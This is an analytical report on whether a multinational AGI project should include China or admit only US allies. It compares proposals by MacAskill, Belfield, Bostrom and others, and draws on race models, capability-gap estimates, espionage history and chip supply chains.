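# Joint AGI projects: including China or admitting only allies

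## The membership question and the main proposals

In a joint AGI project, several governments would sponsor and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). No such project exists as of December 2026. Private companies build the most capable AI systems. The leading companies are in the United States, and their closest followers are in China. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he knew of no frontier effort under an international organisation and no publicly known one under a national government. Companies have remained in the lead since.

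Writers who propose joint AGI projects have looked for models in the Manhattan Project, the physics laboratory CERN, and Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Most hope that governments that build AGI together will not race each other to it. They disagree about who should belong. Some would put the United States and China in one project, some would admit only democracies and American allies, and some would begin with a small group and let other states in later.

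In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill compares a project run mainly by democracies with three alternatives. Compared with a project run by the US government alone, he expects the democratic project to constrain the power of any single country and perhaps hold a larger lead, since its members pool their resources, but also to have more bureaucracy and more trouble keeping secrets. Compared with regulated private companies, he thinks it is more likely to gain a monopoly on AGI, which could calm the race but also concentrate power and reduce innovation. A United Nations project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but he thinks it is less feasible and expects it to concede more to authoritarian governments. He lists racing and conflict among the possible downsides if China stays out.

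The project's monopoly lasts only as long as no outside state can build AGI. If excluded, China would remain a competitor, perhaps a more determined one, but admitting it would let its engineers learn how the models work and give its officials a say in how the project uses them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), who support open membership, concede in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that inclusion may directly reduce security.

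### Terms

AGI, as MacAskill defines it, means an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do, at lower cost. He notes that this is a much higher bar than some people intend. Hausenloy and colleagues quote a looser definition, which requires only that a system outperform people at *most* economically valuable work and sets no condition on cost. A project aiming for the looser target would reach it sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on who should be a member.

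A frontier training run trains a model at least as capable as any yet built. Nearly every proposal restricts such runs outside the project, so a treaty needs a limit that inspectors can check. The limit is usually set on the amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, show how quickly a fixed ceiling becomes outdated. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In July 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen3 model trained with less than a quarter of that. It scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this problem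 and wanted the ceiling lowered over time.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model without having to train it. Some developers publish their weights, and the resulting models are called open-weight models, but the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret. In a joint project, a spy would try to steal the weights, and a member with a full copy could leave with the finished model.

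A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, in time or capability. MacAskill sees great value in being able to pause, even for just a few months, while AI systems are speeding up AI research. Developers could use such a pause to find and fix dangerous behaviour. A developer with a three-month lead can pause like this at most once before the next competitor catches up.

Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work for fear that a competitor will finish first. It exists because safety work takes time or computing power, or reduces performance, a burden that Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax". A developer that does this work falls behind one that skips it.

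In this report, a rival is a state that can run a competing frontier effort and that the other members distrust, which in practice mostly means China. An allied project is a joint AGI project that is limited to the United States and friendly states and excludes China. An inclusive project has both the United States and China as members.

### Who can build frontier AI

As of December 2026, the frontier AI companies are American, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch attributes every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 to the United States, although it also lists Google DeepMind under Britain. No other ally has a company close to the frontier. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch's index, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Allies would mainly contribute the machines and components needed to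 make advanced chips. MacAskill counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to that supply chain.

China is the only country besides the United States with developers near the frontier, and it has many. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, including DeepSeek. In a project that included China, the US government would have to bring about three companies under common rules, while the Chinese government would have to be responsible for dozens, any of which might be the next to reach the frontier.

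Estimates of how far behind those companies are depend heavily on who measures and how. The smallest are given as percentages. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7 percent in March 2026 and the two countries having traded the lead several times since early 2025. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the gap at around 3 percent in October.

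A 3 percent gap in the Stanford ranking could still reflect a lead that matters a good deal, because the significance of a percentage depends on the scale. On Epoch's index, the top score rose 22 percent, from 126 to 154, in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. At that pace, 3 percent of the score represents about five months of work. The Stanford ranking uses a different scale, so this conversion does not apply to it exactly.

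Estimates in months are easier to interpret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open-weight model lagged at release by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. On that date Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A lag measured this way drops with each Chinese release and grows until the next, so a single reading can understate or overstate China's lag by a month or more.

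Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, in data to December 2025. Its four-month average for 2026 measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, regardless of where their developers are based. Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be level with an OpenAI model eight months older and said the gap was widening. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the gap had stayed roughly constant in independent measurements and said CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

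DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the choice of measure can affect estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI. According to the Stanford report, it briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, but by Raschka's method it was 130 days behind when it came out.

The gap also varies by skill, and it looks wider in hacking, the skill that worries security officials most. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's general measure. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes examined its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that the model scored 32.2 percent overall,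 against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and the best open-weight one on Epoch's index of cyber skills.

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Measuring the lag with open-weight models alone can make China look weaker than it is, because some Chinese companies also keep their strongest models closed. For general ability, a lag of three to nine months is a fair reading of the evidence.

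The American lead is much larger in computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put American AI computing capacity at about nine times China's, and Wang put it at roughly seven times. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a far lower estimate, with the United States holding 46 percent of global computing capacity and China 21 percent, a ratio of little more than two to one (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Much of the difference may be because Wu spoke of computing capacity in general, while Parrack and Wang were writing about AI.

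Parrack thinks this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems take over AI research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more parallel experiments, and later more AI workers across the economy and the armed forces. If that is right, the country with more chips could recover its lead in models even after letting it shrink. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. This objection bears directly on membership, because a joint project is one way for the American side to pool its computing power.

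Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier despite having much less computing power, partly because they draw on American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They therefore ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. The more China's progress depends on American models, the less China could gain on a joint project that paused, provided the project kept its models private.

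### The proposals side by side

The table lists five proposals, ordered from inclusive membership to allies only. Three are those of Hausenloy and colleagues, MacAskill, and Bostrom. The other two are a US-led allied partnership that Haydn Belfield proposed in 2025 and a draft agreement from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

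| Proposal | Author and date | Members | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | MIRI researchers, 2025 | The United States, China and other states that sign | Leads together with the United States |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Every state that signs | Member, possibly a founder |
| Open global investment | Bostrom, 2025 | Shareholders from around the world in one or more companies | May buy shares |
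| Intelsat for AGI | MacAskill, for Forethought, 2026 | The United States and eight other founders; others may join | May join, but not as a founder |
| Allied partnership | Belfield, 2025 | The United States and its allies | Outside |

Two of the five proposals are not, strictly speaking, joint AGI projects. The MIRI draft would limit development rather than build AGI, but it belongs in the comparison because it gives China an equal part in deciding what happens to AGI. Bostrom would leave companies to build AGI and let foreigners own shares in them, including the citizens and governments of rival powers, so that governments could regulate and invest without having to run a project themselves.

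The proposals also differ in how much they forbid, which partly explains their membership. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Such a ban fails if one capable state refuses to sign, so its designers have little choice but to invite every state. MacAskill asks members to stop frontier training outside the project and hopes to persuade other countries to comply by offering them benefits, so he can start with nine states. An allied partnership can begin with even fewer, but its members must cope with whatever China does next.

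### What the choice depends on

Excluding China might speed up its AI development. An allied project might change little, since Chinese companies already compete hard with each other and with American ones. But it might persuade the Chinese government that it faces permanent subordination, and lead it to pool its companies' chips and staff in a national effort. With a gap of three to nine months, even a modest acceleration would use up much of the time the allies had hoped to spend on safety.

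One concern about including China is that too much American knowledge would leak. China already learns from American models without being a member. Membership would add what its engineers lawfully learned at work, which they could take home if the project broke up. The loss would be greatest if the American lead rests on methods that engineers can remember, and smaller if it rests on chips, which would stay where they are.

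It is unclear whether either the United States or China would accept a joint project. MacAskill left China off his list of founders because he presumed that the United States would refuse. The Chinese government would have to join a project in which the United States holds 52 percent of the votes, while Chinese companies are a few months behind the leading AI developers.

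## How membership changes the pressure to race

Merging AI developers into a joint project leaves fewer of them to race. It may also widen the project's lead over outsiders and make them more hostile. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) compares these effects using a simple model.

### The model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Losing teams do no harm, whatever their safety level, because they never finish their AI.

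In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a competitor's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. They look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

In this model, more enmity always increases the risk, and more teams and more information usually do too. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of disaster of 0 percent if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 percent. Information can increase the risk because a team that learns it has a close competitor has a reason to drop precautions.

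Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. This is because a careless winner is then likely only if every team is weak. When enmity between teams is low, the race can also be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

### Safety equals the lead divided by enmity

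The case in which teams know each other's capabilities is the closest to AI today, since outsiders can test most leading models. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team must set its own safety level below *s* − Δ. A team that wins can expect a payoff equal to its safety level, so the second team can get at most *s* − Δ by overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds safely with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team. It therefore stays behind as long as

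*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, and safety cannot exceed 1, so it chooses min(1, Δ/*e*).

This matches the result in the paper. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same expression as a limiting case of a more general model. It also gives the second team's safety level, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. When Δ is smaller than *e*, this makes the two teams' scores equal, so the leader would lose if it raised its safety level any further.

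Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so Δ measures the lead as a fraction of what a team could gain by dropping them. If dropping them would save a developer a year, a three-month lead would be a Δ of 0.25 and a nine-month lead a Δ of 0.75. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety would be 0.31 with the three-month lead and 0.94 with the nine-month lead. Current estimates of China's lag are therefore consistent with both a reckless race and a fairly safe one, and nobody knows how much time a developer would save.

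### A worked example

Suppose an American team leads a Chinese one by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The table shows what happens if the United States and its allies merge their efforts and double the lead to 0.4. It also shows how hostility and a Chinese response could change the result.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any merger | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
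| Allies merge | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Allies merge and enmity rises | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| China also pools its resources | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| One project contains both teams | No race | No race | 1 | 0% |

An allied project makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Here enmity rises by a quarter, so the lead must end up above 0.25. If China responded by pooling and cut the allies' lead from 0.4 to 0.3, safety would be 0.3, still slightly better than before the merger. If the lead fell back to 0.2, everyone would be worse off than if the allies had never merged.

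Exclusion also does less harm when relations are already very bad, because the model caps enmity (*e*) at 1. If enmity starts at 0.8, it can rise by only a quarter. If it starts at 0.4, it can rise to two and a half times its starting level, and the allies would then need a lead two and a half times as large to offset the increase.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but American companies presumably fear each other's success less than China's. With different enmities, the derivation above sets a separate limit of Δ/*e* for each competitor, and the leader has to stay within the lowest. Suppose a second American company is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.25, while a Chinese company is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8. The American competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.2 and the Chinese one to 0.25. Merging the two American companies would raise safety only to 0.25,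 unless the merged company also moved faster. Admitting allies that have no frontier developer removes no competitor, so it reduces the risk only if their chips, money or staff widen the lead.

### Many developers, two blocs or one project

If China responded to an allied project by pooling its companies, many developers would become two blocs. In these models, a single developer is safer than several competing ones, but modellers disagree about whether two are safer than many.

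*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that adding laboratories generally makes each one race harder. A laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and that share shrinks as the number of laboratories grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Both papers imply that moving from many developers to two would reduce the pressure to race.

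Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that competitors are most reckless when there are two of them. In this model, the least careful competitor determines the risk for everyone, and the competitors then use the technology they have built to fight over a prize. A little extra power changes the odds of winning a lot when there are two competitors but rarely changes who wins when there are many, so two have more reason to take risks for it. By Polborn's formula, two competitors are under more pressure than three only if winning is worth less to them than avoiding the catastrophe. That is plausible if the catastrophe is human extinction, so two blocs may not be safer than today's field.

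Pooling resources could still make an allied project more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, they can put extra resources into both speed and safety. In the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

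An allied project could also slow down and hope that China follows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a credible commitment to safety would lead competitors to slow down as well. But Gan calculates that when one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all of them collectively, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone.

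### When a wider lead is more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead never makes things worse, because the leader always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology, moving by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. At the lowest level, it has only a version it barely understands. At the middle level, it can choose between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker one it understands better. At the top level, it can deploy safely.

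The danger depends on enmity and on how likely the laggard's weaker technology is to work. If either is low enough, both states wait until they have mastered the technology. At intermediate values, the laggard holds back while it is behind, but both states take some risk if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. When enmity and the laggard's chances are both high, the laggard gambles on a version it barely understands. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same power from a version it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, this cuts the chance of disaster per attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent.

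China is only months behind and looks like a capable and hostile laggard. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a leader facing such a laggard can reduce the danger by letting it catch up, as an inclusive project would, or by pulling so far ahead that it gives up, as an allied project might. An allied project that gained only a modest lead could leave China desperate but still capable. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it cannot be used to estimate how many months ahead the allies would need to be. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading it as advice to widen or narrow gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

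A little experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. Each unsafe move raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead, and players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had. However, the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered. The effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Individuals playing for themselves are also a poor stand-in for governments.

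*Safety Not Guaranteed* also bears on whether an allied project should share safety research with China. Making a technology safer can encourage states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent, and hold back if it is above about 20 percent. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely. This is less of a problem at high enmity, because states are already willing to deploy dangerous technology and safety research can only reduce the danger. Sharing safety methods would therefore be a better choice with a very hostile China than with a moderately hostile one, at least if the methods only partly remove the risk.

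### What rivals know about each other

Membership also affects what governments know about each other's progress. Members of an inclusive project would see much of each other's work, while an allied project would have reason to hide its work from China. Armstrong and colleagues found that information often makes races more dangerous, but they assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. In their model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

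When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety sharply if they are close. The cut in safety outweighs the drop in competition only when decisiveness is high. For one set of parameter values, with an enmity of 0.9, open information is safer than private information up to a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous beyond that. Having states know nothing, even about their own capability, is at least as safe as having them know only their own, but no government could arrange that.

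The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm secrecy can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. This shows how fear of being behind can drive a build-up, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because the number of missiles doesn't measure how carefully either side built them.

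Whether an allied project should let China verify its lead depends on how large the lead is. If it is large, verification could discourage a race. If it is small and AGI is close enough for small advantages to decide the outcome, revealing it could make both sides more reckless. The allies would have to choose a policy on secrecy before they knew which of these cases applied.

A leader might also share knowledge without offering membership. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study pacts in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and receives other discoveries in return. Such pacts can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for winning are high, they work only if the gap between the two sides is within a certain range.

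### Inside a single project

The bottom row of the table is too optimistic. *Racing to the Precipice*, *Safety Not Guaranteed* and the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues all treat each team as a single actor. They leave out rivalry inside a project, secret parallel efforts, and accidents that happen without a race.

In Gan's model, ending the rivalry between laboratories would require all of them to publish their findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and withhold some research. American and Chinese teams in a joint project could do the same, each saving its best ideas in case the project failed.

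If an inclusive project broke up, its members might leave with nearly the same knowledge, which would bring both Δ and safety close to zero. Suppose safety is 1 if the project holds together and 0 if it breaks up before finishing. The inclusive project is then safer than an allied project at 0.5 only if the chance of a break-up is below 50 percent, and safer than one at 0.2, the level after China has pooled its resources, if that chance is below 80 percent. This somewhat understates the safety of inclusion, because the United States would keep its much larger supply of chips after a break-up and therefore some of its lead. The comparison also implies that the coalition's stability matters as much as its membership.

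A government could also join a project and secretly keep a national programme going. Fudenberg and Koh examine a similar problem between two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and think their results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm can race or keep pace with safety research. If the risk of disaster is low, they race. If it is high enough, both can hold back, no matter how long either could hide its work. At risks between these levels, restraint lasts only if each firm discovers the other's progress quickly enough, because a long delay lets a cheat build a large lead. Inspections would therefore matter most at these intermediate risks.

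However, faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), reports a related result about firms deciding when to stop development permanently. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first discourage firms from stopping early, because each would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

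A project with no competitors can still have an accident. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises only the laboratories' own payoffs, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Governments that also counted their citizens' losses might choose to go slower still. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 75 percent, so they are not forecasts.

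## The case for admitting only allies

In the race models, an allied project reduces the danger only if it increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity. Supporters expect a wide lead. They also argue that a rival inside the project would steal from it and that democracies would use AGI better, two considerations the models leave out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan. Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025.

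### Belfield's partnership

Belfield wants the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies to build frontier AI together. He names Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as possible partners. He thinks CERN is a poor model because particle physics has little military use and frontier AI has a great deal. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. Allies belong to one of three tiers, depending partly on how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and how soon they get access. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

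The partnership would develop in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and commit money to it. Companies will already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the governments promise to buy the next one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model, with safety tests before, during and after training. Users in member countries reach the model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country receive the weights.
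3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger cluster and a new model. They face a similar decision every one or two years.
4. The remaining private and national frontier projects join. Belfield would not ban companies from frontier training. Instead, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else until the next generation arrived.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries. China stays outside, but the partnership could share information with it and accept inspections like those under arms-control treaties.

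American companies would keep their own frontier projects until the fourth phase, so the partnership would not end the race between them at first. That phase would come only after two new generations of chips, which would take at least two to four years at the pace Belfield gives.

Belfield expected that, if 2024 cost trends continued, a leading data centre in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. The member governments would probably borrow to pay their shares, spreading the debt over several treasuries. Companies and large investors would contribute too, because they expect to profit from frontier AI. Allies would also bring chips and chipmaking machines, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

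The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Belfield considers several voting systems but thinks each could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions and to inform or consult its partners. The partners could negotiate terms before joining, and afterwards they could object to decisions or leave.

### How Belfield ranks the alternatives

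Belfield compares this partnership with a project run by private companies and one run by a single government. He ranks the three on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people widely accept it as fair) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure (outsiders cannot steal the models) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (no deployment without rigorous testing) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
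| Non-adversarial (no harmful race) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful (little risk of provoking a conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who run it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's judgement, not measurements. They don't show how large the differences are or how much each property matters, so five first places don't prove that the allied project is the best choice, and its last place for feasibility could outweigh them all. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind urged leaders at the G7 summit to form a US-led AI coalition. According to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), they wanted it to shape rules and standards, which is much less than building AGI together, and even so, no binding commitments followed.

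The table also has no column for a project that includes China, so it can support inviting allies into an American effort but not keeping China out. Belfield's main reason for excluding China is espionage.

### Espionage by a member

Belfield thinks that including an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for AI developers, and only the top two protect against a determined state. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third. Reaching the top levels could mean investigating employees' finances and private lives, restricting their foreign travel, and turning away people with close friends or family in adversarial states. A project that included China could not apply that last rule to its Chinese staff, and the Chinese government, which it would most need to guard against, would choose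 some of the people working inside it. Anything they stole would add to what they learned lawfully.

The best-known objection is that an allied project has leaked before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, became a British citizen and was cleared to work on Britain's atomic project. In 1943 he moved to the Manhattan Project. At Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, he gained a thorough knowledge of how it worked, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988)*. He passed secrets to the Soviet Union. *What's the Context?* (2020), a post by British government historians, recounts that his arrest in 1950 halted atomic talks between Britain, the United States and Canada.

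The Soviet Union was outside the Manhattan Project and got its secrets anyway. But as a member it would have had the designs without needing Fuchs, so his case does not show that membership makes no difference. His case is better evidence that allies bring risks of their own, since he entered the project through Britain. Even that evidence is mixed, because a purely American project would also have leaked, since Americans spied for the Soviet Union too, as Belfield points out.

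Combining Western projects might not make them much safer from China. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and if it were big enough, its extra staff and buildings would give spies more ways in. They expect centralisation to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

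China could steal the models more easily from inside a joint project, but that does not show that excluding China would keep them secret. Allied governments should base their plans on the part of their lead that would survive a theft, which is mostly their supply of chips.

### Who would control the lead

Belfield also bases his argument about the lead on allied control of the chip supply. He writes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide. Governments control some items because they have both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses, but each of those has between six and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and other essential suppliers are in Japan and South Korea. If these countries worked with the United States, Belfield expects they would have a clear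 lead over any Chinese project and use some of it for safety. He would reinforce the lead with a separate agreement restricting chip exports.

But American companies already buy these chips. Membership would widen the lead only if it increased chip production, gave the project chips that would have gone elsewhere, or combined computing power that companies now hold separately. Belfield's stronger point may be that allies could refuse to help an American project that excluded them. They could even start their own, and in 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. Belfield doubts that they would, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

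The United States would host the clusters and make the decisions, so any lead the partnership gained would mostly belong to it. The allies would have the most bargaining power before they delivered the chips. If they left afterwards, they would slow the building of the next cluster but would not get back the chips they had already supplied.

Britain had a similar experience after the war. It had a formal say in the atomic bomb project while it was under way, but could not hold the United States to the partnership once the bomb existed. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. They set up a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree on the programme of work, and let the US president set the terms on which Britain could benefit commercially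 after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended technical co-operation, and in 1948 a looser arrangement replaced the agreement. The two countries did not sign a comprehensive treaty on nuclear co-operation until 1958.

A more recent episode suggests that allies cannot take access to American AI for granted. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for every user, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). In AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company said the order did not specify the security concerns behind it. The models returned on 1 July, as a Lawfare analysis noted in October. The United States had not guaranteed its allies access, so it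 broke no promise to them. The order shows that allies can lose access when they have no treaty, though a treaty might have made the United States more careful.

In his Forethought proposal, MacAskill plans for the danger that the United States might seize the data centres after the project has built AGI. All founding members would have switches that could shut the data centres down, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights. Belfield's partners would have no such safeguards.

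### Democratic values

MacAskill gives two reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies. He thinks democratic governments are more likely than authoritarian ones to reflect on moral questions, compromise and trade. He also thinks a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member will fear the others and demand checks on their power. Few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats, so the median leader in a coalition would very rarely want to.

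If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting authoritarian power, the chance that a majority of them wanted it would be about 0.09 percent. The real figure would be higher, because the same crisis or political movement could affect several countries at once.

But the median leader matters only if the members have similar power. In MacAskill's plan, the United States has a majority of the votes, which is enough to settle most decisions, so the risk for those is still 10 percent. Only major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. In Belfield's partnership, where the United States makes all the decisions, the partners' good intentions would help only if the partners were willing to leave.

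Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, adds survey evidence. Across 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. These figures give some support for choosing a democratic coalition over a project in which the whole world votes. They are less relevant to an inclusive project, in which China might be a single member with a minority of the votes, and they measure citizens' views, not what governments would do with AGI.

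Only one of MacAskill's two reasons, that democracies govern better, also counts against admitting China. The other is that members would check each other. If they do so because they fear each other, that reason favors admitting China, since a rival would be the most watchful member.

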